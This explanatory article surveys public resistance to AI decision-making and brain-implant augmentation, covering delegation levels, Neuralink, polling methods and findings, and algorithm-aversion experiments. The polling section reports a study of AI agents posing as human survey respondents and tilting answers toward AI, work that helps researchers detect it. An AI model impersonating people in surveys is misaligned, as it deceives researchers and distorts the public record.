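# Human resistance to AI decision-making and to human augmentation, and whether it can shape the future

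## What people are refusing, and how refusal is measured

Human resistance to AI decision-making is people's reluctance or refusal to let software make decisions that they think a person should make. Resistance to human augmentation is reluctance to let technology raise healthy people above the usual range of human ability, for instance through a chip in the brain. People can express either kind of resistance through questionnaire answers, street protests, lawsuits or statutes. Whether resistance can change the future is disputed. Technological determinists, who believe that social choices can do little to alter how technology develops, expect it to have very little effect.

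A person can hold either objection without the other, but the two often appear together. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV launched an encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching, on AI and transhumanism, the movement to take people beyond their present biological limits. According to The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo XIV launches first encyclical* (2026), he warned that such technologies must serve human dignity, not domination, exclusion or war.

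### Four steps of delegation

Delegation means letting a machine make a decision, as distinct from letting it inform or recommend one. Engineers have been grading the ground in between for decades. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) traces the habit to Sheridan and Verplank, who in 1978 set out ten levels between manual work and full automation. The levels differ in what the machine does, in how it informs the person, and in whether the person decides, approves or vetoes. Ten is more than most arguments need. Four steps are enough, and an application for a bank loan can pass through all of them:

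1. The machine informs. Software collects the applicant's income, debts and missed payments and estimates the chance of default. A loan officer reads the estimate and decides.
2. The machine recommends. The software adds a verdict, "refuse". The officer still decides, and may lend anyway.
3. The machine decides under review. The software refuses the loan, and an officer can overturn the refusal.
4. The machine decides alone. The refusal goes out and nobody at the bank can change it.

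The final say is the authority to make or overturn the decision after the machine gives its output. The officer has this authority until the machine decides alone.

"Decision under review" covers many arrangements, because people can review a decision before or after it takes effect. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) gives the example of a crowded hospital where a model sorts patients for emergency care. In one version, a nurse checks every preliminary finding before anyone acts on it. A bank could similarly have an officer read each loan refusal before sending it. It could also wait for complaints, but then the review would protect only applicants who suspect a mistake and have the patience to complain. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, counts automated lending as supervised only if people can override the decisions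 afterwards. The same software would therefore move up or down the steps if the bank changed its complaints procedure.

The official description of a decision also doesn't always match what happens. A loan officer who follows every recommendation has delegated the decision, even if the bank's rules leave it to the officer. The European Union's Court of Justice took a similar view in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that supplies lenders with credit scores. Although the bank granted or refused the loan, the court treated SCHUFA's score itself as an automated decision. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, the court relied on a finding that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Because that finding was about how banks behave, the same score might have counted only as information if loan officers had regularly lent to people with poor scores.

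### One implant, two purposes

Therapy uses a device or procedure to restore a lost or missing function. Augmentation changes a healthy person's body or brain to give abilities beyond the usual human range. (Writers on automation also use "augmentation" to mean software helping a worker with a task, but that is AI assistance, a separate matter.) The same hardware could in principle be used for both therapy and augmentation. One example is the brain implant made by Neuralink, a company Elon Musk founded in 2016. The implant is a brain-computer interface, a device that records or stimulates brain activity and links it to a computer.

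The therapy already has users. In *The Merge*, the journalist Ashlee Vance profiles Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down in an accident in 2016. For eight years he operated a screen with a stick held in his mouth. In January 2024 he became the first person to receive the implant. A surgeon removed a circle of his skull, and a robot sewed threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. He could then move a cursor by thinking about where it should go. The current design has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads, according to Financial Express' *Neuralink unveils 'Telepathy', ‘Blindsight’*.

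Augmentation is so far a forecast, and much of that forecast comes from Musk. NDTV Profit's *Neuralink Working On Technologies That Could Alter How People Perceive And Interact* reports his prediction that Neuralink's implant will one day carry information faster than speech or typing, and adds that this remains a long-term ambition. The News International's *Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities* (2026) attributes the phrase "superhuman cybernetic abilities" to him. The company's best published speed is 75 words a minute, with 5.8% of them wrong, which one participant in a speech trial produced in the first week. That would be a great gain for someone who cannot talk, but it is slower than ordinary conversation.

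Some cases are hard to classify as either therapy or augmentation. Neuralink is also developing an implant called Blindsight, which sends camera images straight to the visual cortex of blind people. The first users should expect to see something like coarse pixels. Financial Express reports that later versions might exceed natural sight and add infrared or radar. Such a version would treat a blind woman's disability and also give her a sense that no sighted person has. On a strict reading of the definition, this would not be augmentation because she was not healthy to begin with, though other people might well disagree. A regulator who approved the device for blindness would also have approved most of what a buyer seeking augmentation would want.

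Therapy can also involve delegating tasks to AI. In late October 2026, Neuralink's engineers spent 72 hours at the home of a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that had left him unable to move or speak. *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026), a Russian technology report, describes a prototype they tried there. The user silently says "Hey, Neuralink" and states a task, and Grok, an AI agent, takes over the computer to carry it out. Someone might gladly accept the implant but still want to operate the computer himself.

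### Machine dominance and augmented dominance

Many of the particular objections stem from fear of two possible futures. In the first, machine dominance, AI systems make most consequential decisions and ordinary people have little influence. This could happen without a machine revolt. Banks, hospitals, employers and ministries could each have sensible local reasons to let AI go from recommending to deciding, and people would lose the final say in most of the places that matter. In the second, augmented dominance, people with enhanced abilities make those decisions and unaugmented people have just as little influence.

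Some people see augmentation as the way to escape machine dominance. They argue that people lose influence because software takes in more information and acts on it before anyone can type a reply, so consulting a person causes delay. A faster connection between brain and computer, they argue, would let people keep up. Silicon Valley calls the end point "the Merge", which Vance describes as the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one. Vance writes that Arbaugh loved the idea of becoming a cyborg.

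Those who reject both futures argue that augmentation would only change who dominates, because people who could not afford an implant, or did not want brain surgery, would answer to those who had one. They also argue that a faster connection to an AI does not determine who does the thinking. If the AI proposes the plan and the person merely assents quickly, the machine still dominates. They add that once some workers or soldiers have implants, others may lose their place if they decline, so the choice would not be entirely free.

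Much of the argument depends on whether a merged person would contribute anything that the AI could not do alone, which nobody yet knows. If they would, the case for augmentation as a defence has some force. If the human part only slows things down, competition would lead to its removal, and the implant would only have delayed the person's replacement. The objection about inequality applies in either case.

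### From an opinion to a law

News coverage tends to use "backlash" for four different things, which the loan example can illustrate. A woman who tells a pollster that she would not want software to decide on her mortgage is expressing an attitude. If she turns down a bank that works this way and goes to one with a loan officer, that is a personal refusal. If she and other borrowers form a group, picket branches and lobby the regulator, that is organised opposition. The fourth is a law or a halted project, which here would mean the legislature requiring an officer to review every loan refusal, or the bank abandoning the system.

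Public attitudes, organized campaigns and official action can each occur without the others. An attitude can be nearly universal and lead to nothing because nobody cares enough to act on it. A small, determined group can win a law that most people never asked for. Officials sometimes act before there is any public pressure.

What people tell a pollster they would do (their stated preference) can differ from what they do when the choice is real (their revealed preference). Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, a guide by the American polling organisation, notes that respondents understate their drinking and tax evasion and may overstate how often they go to church. Predicting their own reaction to a device that is not on sale must be harder than reporting their past behaviour accurately. Arbaugh hesitated when a friend told him about the Neuralink trial, but the prospect of doing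 more for himself won him over. His alternative was a stick held in his mouth, so his choice is poor evidence of what a healthy office worker would do.

Behaviour can mislead too. If every bank in town uses the same software, an applicant's submitting to it shows little more than that she needs a mortgage. Someone who avoids the software may simply distrust machines even when they do the job better than people, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) describes this aversion as sometimes unconscious.

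### What a poll can measure

Most of the evidence on attitudes comes from polls, whose accuracy depends a good deal on how the pollster found the respondents. Pollsters recruit a probability-based panel by drawing addresses or telephone numbers at random from a list that covers most of the population, so they know the chance of selecting each one. An opt-in sample consists of volunteers who come through advertisements or reward sites, or who sign up on their own. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* checked three samples of each kind against official figures on 28 subjects such as voting, health and work. The probability-based panels were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points, and the opt-in samples by 5.8.

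Random selection does not remove every bias from a survey. All three probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 presidential election by 8 or 9 percentage points, which fits earlier evidence that civically active people are more likely to join such panels. The panels would probably also overstate attendance at protests against AI.

A worse problem with opt-in samples is that some respondents are not who they claim to be. In 2025 Britain's Bible Society published a survey by the polling company YouGov in which monthly churchgoing among people aged 18 to 24 had risen from 4% to 16% in six years. RNS's *UK’s Bible Society on the defensive after retracting report on revival* (2026) describes the retraction, and NatCen's *No revival in sight* explains that YouGov traced the flaw to apparently fraudulent responses. The British Social Attitudes survey, which samples at random, had shown no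 such rise. According to Pew Research Center, it found that 8% of 18- to 34-year-olds were Christian churchgoers in 2018 and 6% in 2024.

Some responses to online surveys may now come from AI agents. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) built a set of tests that people pass easily and AI agents mostly fail, such as checking whether typing has a human rhythm. They ran the tests on seven platforms where researchers recruit paid participants. Failure rates ranged from 6% to 41% across the platforms, compared with 2.4% among people tested in person, though some of the failures may be humans who pasted in text. Respondents who failed the tests also rated using AI to fill in surveys as more ethical, with an average of 2.47 compared with 1.04 among those who passed. Including them therefore made the public look friendlier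 to AI on that question than it was.

Gallup, the polling company, relays a warning from the American association for pollsters that margins of error have limited value for opt-in samples. It also points out that opt-in panels leave out people without internet access. Those people could easily differ from everyone else on questions about technology. Opt-in samples are more trustworthy for comparisons within the sample. If a researcher splits the sample at random and asks each half a different question, both halves share the same defects, so a difference between their answers probably comes from the question.

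Such splits show how much wording can change answers. According to Pew's guide, 68% of Americans in January 2003 favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule, but only 43% favoured it when the question added that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties. The order of questions matters too. In a December 2008 poll, 88% of people who had just been asked to rate President Bush said they were dissatisfied with the state of the country, compared with 78% of those who had not. Two polls with different wording therefore cannot establish a trend, even if the same company ran both.

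In questions about AI, the ambiguous word is usually "use". "Should banks use AI in lending?" could refer to any of the four steps, and a respondent who accepts AI that provides information may strongly object to AI that decides without review. *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do* (2019) avoids this by offering four degrees of AI help: full automation, AI in the lead, the human in the lead, and no AI. But its question is about a task the respondent would be doing, which in lending is the loan officer's position. The applicant, who has to live with the result, might choose differently, and a poll that doesn't specify the role will mix answers from both points of view.

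### Stop, slow, steer

Resistance can stop a technology, slow it, or steer it, so that it arrives in a different form or under different rules. Opponents of automated lending have stopped it at a bank that gives it up for good, and slowed it at one that postpones it for five years. They have steered it if a bank goes ahead but has an officer who actually reads every loan refusal.

The verdict can change with time and distance. A ban that a later government repeals turns out to have been a delay, and a ban in one city may make no difference to the country. So it helps to put the same five questions to every case:

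1. What did people refuse?
2. Who refused it?
3. By what means?
4. What changed?
5. Did the change last, or did the activity move elsewhere?

The first question is what exactly people are refusing, since opponents of "AI in banking" may object only to decisions that cannot be appealed. The second is who is refusing, which could be loan applicants, loan officers whose jobs are at stake, or politicians who may have had no contact with either group. They could refuse through a boycott, a strike, a court case or a vote. Measuring the effect requires evidence of a change other than the amount of complaint. That change must then be compared with what the bank would have done anyway, because companies also drop products that lose money.

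The last question takes the most work to answer. Suppose a bank withdraws its software and the applicants then borrow from an online lender that runs the same program. The number of automated loan decisions hardly changes, but anyone who studied only the bank would count the withdrawal as a success.

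## What polls find about letting AI make decisions

Most American adults have now used an AI tool, but very few want one to make important decisions about them. For its latest survey, the National AI Opinion Monitor, a Rutgers-led series that began in October 2024, questioned 5,154 adults online between 5 July and 1 August 2026. It asked about five decisions: hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. The Rutgers release *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one person in ten would let AI make the final decision on any of these without human supervision. Between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, wanted no AI involved at all.

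### The answer depends on the step

Other respondents would accept AI only as a helper. In hiring, 34% would let it assist but not make the final decision, and 26% would in parole. The level of support for AI in hiring therefore depends on what counts as acceptance. Perhaps four in ten Americans would give it some role, but fewer than one in ten would let it choose alone.

The published shares for parole add up to less than 90%, so more than one person in ten gave some other answer. Some may have been undecided, and others may accept a machine that decides under review, an arrangement on which the 2026 polls have little data.

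PureSpectrum, a market research company, recruited volunteers online to fill quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region, and the researchers weighted the answers to match the population. Weighting can't correct every error. Anyone who clicks through a survey at random inflates the rarest answers most, and letting AI decide alone was a rare answer. AI agents may also have filled in some of the forms, and tests by Zhang and colleagues suggest that their answers could be more favorable to AI than people's. Both problems would make Americans look more willing to delegate than they are, so the true share who would let AI decide alone is probably no higher than the survey's figure.

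Two YouGov surveys from December 2025 allow a cleaner comparison between trust in AI to advise and trust in AI to act, because they were run within a week of each other. On 4 December, YouGov asked 1,287 adults how far they trusted AI to provide information or make recommendations, and 31% trusted it while 41% distrusted it. Four days later, it asked 1,187 adults how far they trusted AI to go beyond information and make decisions or take actions. This time 18% trusted it and 53% distrusted it. Most of that difference probably comes from the move from advising to acting. In the earlier survey, 68% also said they would never trust AI to act on their behalf unless they reviewed each action.

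Trust also varies with the kind of decision. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April 2026 and found that 47% had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in AI to provide accurate information. Fewer had that much trust in it to make unbiased decisions (32%) or ethical decisions (23%).

### Planes, layoffs and loans

In late June 2026 YouGov asked 1,126 adult citizens from its opt-in panel whether they would let AI do particular tasks. Some questions went to everyone and specified that no human would review or oversee the AI. Others went only to workers, or only to parents and guardians of children under 18. The table shows the share who said they definitely would not let AI do each task.

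| Task | Who answered | Definitely not |
|---|---|---|
| Fly a passenger plane they were on | All adults | 65% |
| Drive them and their family on the highway | All adults | 57% |
| Choose military targets and fire weapons | All adults | 57% |
| Represent them in a legal dispute | All adults | 55% |
| Decide whether they get a job they applied for | All adults | 55% |
| Be their child's main friend or companion | Parents | 69% |
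| Supervise their child when they cannot | Parents | 60% |
| Decide their child's medical treatment | Parents | 58% |
| Decide whether they or a coworker is laid off | Workers | 61% |
| Decide on their raise or promotion | Workers | 49% |
| Monitor their productivity and report to their manager | Workers | 43% |
| Evaluate their job performance | Workers | 42% |
| Assign their daily tasks and set their schedule | Workers | 31% |

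These figures leave out everyone who answered "probably not", so total refusal is higher. Among workers, refusal rises with what they stand to lose, from 31% for scheduling to 61% for layoffs. Among parents, 58% definitely refuse to let AI choose their child's treatment, but 46% would let it monitor the child's phone and warn them of problems, 40% would let it teach core school subjects, and 39% would let it grade schoolwork and tests.

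In the YouGov survey, 25% would definitely or probably let AI decide, without human oversight, whether to approve their mortgage or loan. In the Opinion Monitor, a Rutgers survey taken a few weeks later, fewer than 10% would allow AI to make that decision unsupervised. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in a month. The Opinion Monitor's respondents could choose an assisting role for AI, which many people who would tolerate an automated loan decision presumably prefer. They were also judging what AI should do to anybody, whereas YouGov's respondents were answering for themselves. Someone who needs a mortgage quickly might accept an AI's approval and still think the practice wrong.

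The discrepancy is even larger when the AI is a manager. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone survey of 1,397 adults, conducted by random dialling between 19 and 23 March. It found that 80% would refuse a job in which an AI program was their boss, assigning their tasks and setting their hours, and only 15% would accept one. In the YouGov survey, just 31% of workers definitely refused to have AI perform these same duties.

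The missing "probably not" answers explain some of this, but not why YouGov found that 69% of workers who use AI at least daily would let it assign their tasks and set their schedule. The word "supervisor" may explain much of the difference, since people can accept a program that sets their schedule and still object to having it as their boss. The samples also differ, because random telephone calls reach people who would never join an online panel and who may be warier of software. Since the polls differ in several ways at once, nobody can say how much each difference contributes.

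A Quinnipiac University poll found that 51% opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36% supported it. The question didn't specify whether an officer must approve each target. YouGov asked about letting AI both select targets and fire on them without an officer's approval, and 57% were definitely opposed. A University of Maryland survey asked about lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a person's decision. Respondents first weighed arguments, including one against a ban, that it could give an advantage to enemies who used the weapons anyway. Afterwards, 74% wanted the United States to work towards a treaty banning the development of these weapons, with about the same support among Republicans (75%) and Democrats (77%).

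### A second reader and a right to a human

In its March telephone survey, the Quinnipiac University Poll tried to rule out poor performance as a reason for refusing AI. It asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, 81% preferred to rely on both, 14% on a human alone and 3% on AI alone.

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, saw this as the same lack of trust that appears throughout the poll. The answers also allow a milder interpretation, since 84% wanted AI to read the scan, either alone or with a human. A patient can believe the proof and still want both readers, because the second may catch what the first missed, and nothing in the question suggested that adding a human would make the result worse. The question was also only about whose information to rely on, which is the lowest level of delegation.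 A patient could have chosen AI alone and still expected a doctor to decide on the treatment. The 14% who would do without the better reader altogether are the people whose refusal is hardest to attribute to doubts about accuracy.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University surveyed 2,122 American adults. More than 73% wanted a legal right to interact with a real person in fields including medicine, the courts, schools and benefits, according to The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026).

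A right to deal with a person is weaker than a right to have a person decide. A benefits office could meet the first right by providing a clerk who explains the software's refusal but has no power to change it. Many respondents probably imagined someone who could change the decision.

Demands for disclosure have much the same limit. In the Rutgers survey, 76% said employers should tell workers and applicants when AI evaluates them, 76% wanted companies to tell customers when AI makes decisions about them, and 77% wanted the same from schools that use it to evaluate students. Fewer than 6% disagreed with any of these. A bank could comply with such a rule by sending a letter saying that software had refused the loan. Agreeing is also easy, since respondents give up nothing by doing so. Providing a human at every counter would cost money, and support for the right to deal with one might shrink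 if people saw that cost in their fees or taxes.

### What has changed, and where

Most of the questions that pollsters have repeated are about AI in general. The longest series tracks whether AI's growing use in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. In 2021, 37% of Americans said they were more concerned. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) put the share at half in June 2025, and Pew Research Center (2026) found 52% among 3,488 adults in June 2026. Nearly all of the rise came by June 2025.

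Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who believed AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The recent rise only returned opinion to about its 2023 level. Among adults under 30, however, the share rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, including 11 points in the last year.

The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) also recorded a sharp rise in the share of people who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The share expecting more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%, while the share without an opinion fell from 18% to 11%, so much of the new pessimism may have come from people who previously had no view. Quinnipiac's 55% is higher than Gallup's figure partly because Gallup's respondents could say that AI does equal amounts of harm and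 good, and 52% of them did.

Yet people's opinion of AI's abilities improved over the same period. Between 2023 and 2026, the share telling Gallup that AI performs worse than people fell by seven percentage points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of those who changed their minds now considered AI about as good as a person, not better. The exception was hiring recommendations, where opinion barely changed.

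In YouGov's spring survey, 50% of respondents thought AI was worse than professionals at choosing job candidates, and 12% thought it was better. For judging court cases, the figures were 57% and 10%. Even looking ten years ahead, 42% expected AI to be worse at choosing candidates and 52% at judging cases. People tend to doubt AI's competence at the same decisions they refuse to delegate to it, so polls like these can't show whether they would still refuse if they thought it was competent.

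The University of Maryland's question on autonomous weapons is one of the few that track opinion on delegating decisions to AI over time. Support for the autonomous weapons treaty has fallen from 81% in 2024 to 74%, a small move towards accepting machine decisions while general opinion of AI was getting worse.

Party politics can also affect the answers. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, Rutgers found 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans confident, while the overall figure barely moved from 46%. The presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican by then, and some respondents were perhaps judging the government that would oversee AI more than the technology. The two parties differed much less on rules, with 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans in favour of strict regulation.

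All of these respondents live in the United States, where people are unusually worried about AI. Faverio and Kikuchi note that concern is lower in many of 24 other countries. But that comparison covers general feelings about AI and doesn't establish whether people elsewhere would let it decide on a loan or a prison sentence. Someone in a less worried country might use AI cheerfully and still expect a human judge. This evidence doesn't show whether people abroad, in Asia for example, accept AI's help but refuse its decisions as Americans do. Finding out would require asking the same carefully translated question about delegation in several countries at once.

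### Using AI and refusing its decisions

Americans' use of AI has changed much faster than their views of it. The share who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in the summer of 2026, according to Rutgers, and 27% now use AI every day. Half of all respondents said they were worried, and daily users were about as likely to say so (48%). The share who said AI made them angry rose from 19% to 30%.

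Other pollsters found the same mixture. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 5,119 people in February, 49% of adults said they use AI chatbots, up from roughly a third in 2024 (The Next Web, 2026), and 40% expected AI to be worse for society. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, while the share who thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time went from 22% to 21%.

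The polls may overstate resistance. On this view, people say they distrust AI but keep using it, and they will get used to its decisions as they got used to its answers. The best evidence for this view is the gap between daily users and people who never use AI. In YouGov's June survey, 52% of daily users would let AI negotiate the price of a major purchase without human oversight, compared with 8% of people who never use it. The figures for choosing the news they see each day were 47% and 4%. Among workers, 59% of daily users would let AI evaluate their job performance, compared with 8% of non-users. If use makes people this much more willing, resistance should fade as use spreads.

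The comparison does not show that using AI changes anyone's mind, because people who like AI are more likely to become daily users. Changes over time provide a rough test. Between the Rutgers surveys, the share of people who had used AI grew by 22 percentage points, while overall confidence in AI stayed at 46%. If becoming a user made a person 40 points more likely to have confidence in AI, which is about the size of the gaps in the YouGov survey, overall confidence should have risen by about nine points. Bad news about AI could have cancelled out a real effect, and many of the new users may use it only occasionally. Still, a large effect should have raised confidence at least somewhat, so the flat trend suggests that much of the gap existed before people started using the tools.

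The Quinnipiac University Poll's March telephone survey also gives little sign that using AI at work makes people more willing to work under it. Among employed people, 49% of white-collar workers used AI to help with their jobs, compared with 18% of blue-collar workers. Yet 88% of white-collar workers were unwilling to have an AI supervisor, compared with 81% of blue-collar workers. Each group had only about 300 people, so the seven-point difference could be chance, but it is in the opposite direction from what we would expect if using AI made people more accepting of it.

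Another explanation is that people accept AI as a tool but not as a decision-maker, which would make heavy use consistent with rejecting its decisions. People can ignore a letter that a chatbot drafts for them, but not a job rejection made by software. YouGov, summing up interviews with Americans, described the public as wanting AI that "helps without taking over". Use also does not always show a preference for AI, since 31% of employed adults told the Rutgers researchers that their job requires them to use it.

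This explanation fits the American figures better. It accounts for the drop in trust when a question moves from information to decisions, and for how use can grow without raising confidence. It fits frequent users less well. Among workers who use AI daily, 59% would let it evaluate their performance, which means accepting it as a judge of themselves. YouGov's published comparisons between users and non-users cover tasks like performance evaluation and price negotiation, but not layoffs or passenger planes, so frequent users may still refuse when the stakes are highest.

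The distinction can also weaken in practice. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) describes an online survey of 1,501 adults that it ran with the polling company Morning Consult. Among heavy users, 58% said they had acted on AI's advice in the previous week without checking it elsewhere. Kyle Dropp, Morning Consult's president, said that people were using AI for decisions about health, money and the law, where the stakes are highest. These users formally kept the final say. But anyone who always follows the advice without checking it is in the same position as the loan officer who never departs from the software's recommendation, and could still sincerely tell a pollster that AI should not make decisions.

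## Experiments on why people reject machine decisions

Resistance to AI decision-making can be based on performance or principle. Performance-based resistance depends on how well or how cheaply the machine works, and should fade as it improves. Principle-based resistance is opposition that a person says would remain even if the machine were better, safer and cheaper. Polls rarely distinguish the two, because both kinds of opponent would give the same answer today. To tell them apart, researchers have given people a machine that outperforms them, or asked them to imagine one, and counted how many still refused to let it decide.

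### Abandoning the better forecaster

Psychologists had known since the 1950s that simple statistical formulas often predict better than experts do, and that experts rarely use them. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey proposed an explanation and tested it in five experiments. In three of them, participants used MBA students' application data to predict how well each student had done. In the other two, they estimated how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes from the same data. Before the round that counted, participants saw how well the model predicted, how well a person did, both, or neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or a person's would determine their bonus.

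The model predicted more accurately than people, whose errors were 15–29% larger on the student task and 90–97% larger on the airline task. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even if they had just seen it outperform a person. They had also seen it make mistakes, which they forgave less readily than human ones.

This tendency, called algorithm aversion, is a reason to doubt that resistance will fade as machines improve. A better machine still makes mistakes, and people see more of them as they use it more.

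The same three researchers published a simple remedy in 2018. Participants predicted how high-school students had scored in a maths test, with help from a model that was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they couldn't change the model's predictions, 32% chose to use it, compared with 76% when they could move each prediction by up to 10 percentiles. In another experiment, 47% accepted the fixed predictions, but 71% accepted ones that they could move by only 2 percentiles. An adjustment that small hardly affects the result, so it mostly gave people a feeling of having a say. A bank could presumably make automated lending more popular with its loan officers by giving them similarly slight control over the decisions.

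Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with a different task. Their 280 online participants predicted how many bicycles people would hire in a given hour, using the weather and the time of day, and could earn up to £5 for accuracy. Some could use the model's predictions only unchanged or not at all. Others could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles, or by as much as they liked. The researchers also showed about half the participants graphs of how the model used each piece of information.

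Again, the chance to adjust made people more willing to use the model. The graphs had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant, but with 280 people split across six groups, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The result is still discouraging for companies and regulators who hope that explaining a decision will make people accept it.

People sometimes have good reason to want control. In the bicycle study, 68 participants beat the model, and 67 of them had been able to see its predictions, which they used and corrected. But most participants did worse than the model would have done alone.

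### When people prefer the machine

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite preference in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). In one of their experiments, people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received a second estimate and could then revise their guess. Everyone received the same estimate, but some believed that an algorithm had produced it and others that it came from people. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

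weight given to advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Participants gave advice an average weight of 0.45 when it was labelled as an algorithm's and 0.30 when the same advice was labelled as coming from people. A weight of 0.45 means that someone who first guesses 150 pounds and is then advised 170 moves 9 of the possible 20 pounds, to 159. Participants also preferred algorithmic advice when forecasting the success of songs and predicting romantic attraction.

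Differences between the two sets of experiments probably explain most of the contradiction. Logg's participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. They could also blend its estimate with their own, so they kept the final say, whereas Dietvorst's participants had to pick one forecaster for the whole round. Logg and her colleagues also found that the preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was the participant's own judgement, and that national security professionals discounted advice from any source. Asking a chatbot a question is much like Logg's experiment, which may be one reason people can use AI heavily and still dislike its decisions. A loan applicant is in neither position, because the bank chooses the forecaster and the applicant has to accept the result.

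People may also turn down a machine's help because they worry about how accepting it will look to others. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 remote workers in the United States to sort images with AI recommendations. Workers could win a contract extension if an evaluator from human resources gave them good feedback. When the evaluator could see how much they relied on AI, they followed its recommendations less often and their performance fell. These workers could have trusted the AI completely and still worried about looking lazy or replaceable. A more accurate AI would not remove that worry and might make it worse, but the worry could disappear quickly if employers came to admire workers who rely on AI.

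### Moral decisions

The aversion is harder to shift when a decision has no answer that everyone would accept as right, as in sentencing a defendant, than when it has a right answer, as in forecasting bicycle hire. In nine studies published in 2018 as *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray asked about moral choices in driving, law, medicine and war. People preferred a human to make these choices, even when the machine's decision turned out well, partly because they thought that machines can neither fully think nor feel. Limiting the machine to advice, or describing it as more expert or more capable of feeling, showed some promise for reducing the aversion, but it was difficult to eliminate.

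More recent work also finds that the machine's role matters. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 153 people considered AI that checks whether others follow moral rules, and 149 considered AI that makes moral decisions itself. The average preference for AI was 46.9 for checking and 34.5 for deciding. Because answers varied widely, this is a modest difference, about a third of a standard deviation. The reasons participants gave are perhaps more useful. Of those asked about checking, 35% mentioned that AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18% for deciding. Of those asked about deciding, 52% said that moral situations need a human because they are emotional, subjective or complex, compared with 33% for checking.

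People trusted human moral advisers more than artificial ones across four studies with more than 2,600 participants, according to the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*. They were especially wary when the AI reasoned as a utilitarian, judging an act by its total consequences. The title of the published paper, *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025), indicates that people also expect AI to reason this way.

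If people object to machine decisions because a machine cannot feel, their objection depends on a belief about machines that could change. They might let an AI decide if they came to think it understood suffering, but someone who believes that only a fellow citizen may punish a citizen would still refuse. Bigman and Gray's explanation fits the first objection better, so some apparently principled resistance could soften, for good reasons or bad ones.

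### 940 occupations and two kinds of AI

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School made the broadest attempt to separate the two kinds of resistance. For *Performance or Principle*, a working paper of October 2025, they surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. According to *Morally Repugnant AI?*, a seminar presentation by Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026), each person saw the official titles and descriptions of ten occupations. For each occupation, they said whether AI with current capabilities should assist workers with their core tasks, and whether it should take over those tasks entirely. They then answered again, imagining AI that outperformed humans in the job at much lower cost.

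Under present AI, a majority supported full automation of 30.0% of occupations. Under the better and cheaper AI, it was 58.3%.

Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance, which economists use to explain why many societies forbid trades such as organ sales even when buyer and seller both want them. Respondents rated their agreement with seven statements, including that the job should stay off limits to machines however advanced AI becomes. Friis and Riley averaged these ratings into a score from 1 to 7 and classed an occupation as off limits if the 95% confidence interval around its average score lay wholly above the midpoint of 4. About 12% of occupations met this threshold.

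The abstract gives these results as percentages. Converted into occupations, they leave a large group that the headline figures pass over:

| Public view of full automation | Share | Occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Majority support with present AI | 30.0% | 282 |
| Majority support only if AI is better and cheaper | 28.3% | 266 |
| No majority even then, but not off limits | about 30% | about 279 |
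| Morally off limits | about 12% | about 113 |

The last two rows assume that no occupation classed as off limits had majority support for automation, which seems likely. If so, nearly a third of occupations are ones that most people would not hand over to a superior machine but do not clearly find repugnant to automate. Respondents may have doubted that the machine would be superior, worried about the workers or been divided. Whether resistance protects a tenth of occupations or two-fifths depends on these occupations, and the survey provides the least information about them.

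The figures for single occupations are also rough. The 23,570 ratings average about 25 per occupation, so when support is near half, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. If true support for automating a job were 45%, 25 randomly chosen people would still produce a majority in favour about three times in ten. Some of these errors cancel across 940 occupations, so the jump from 30% to 58% is much more reliable than the classification of any single job.

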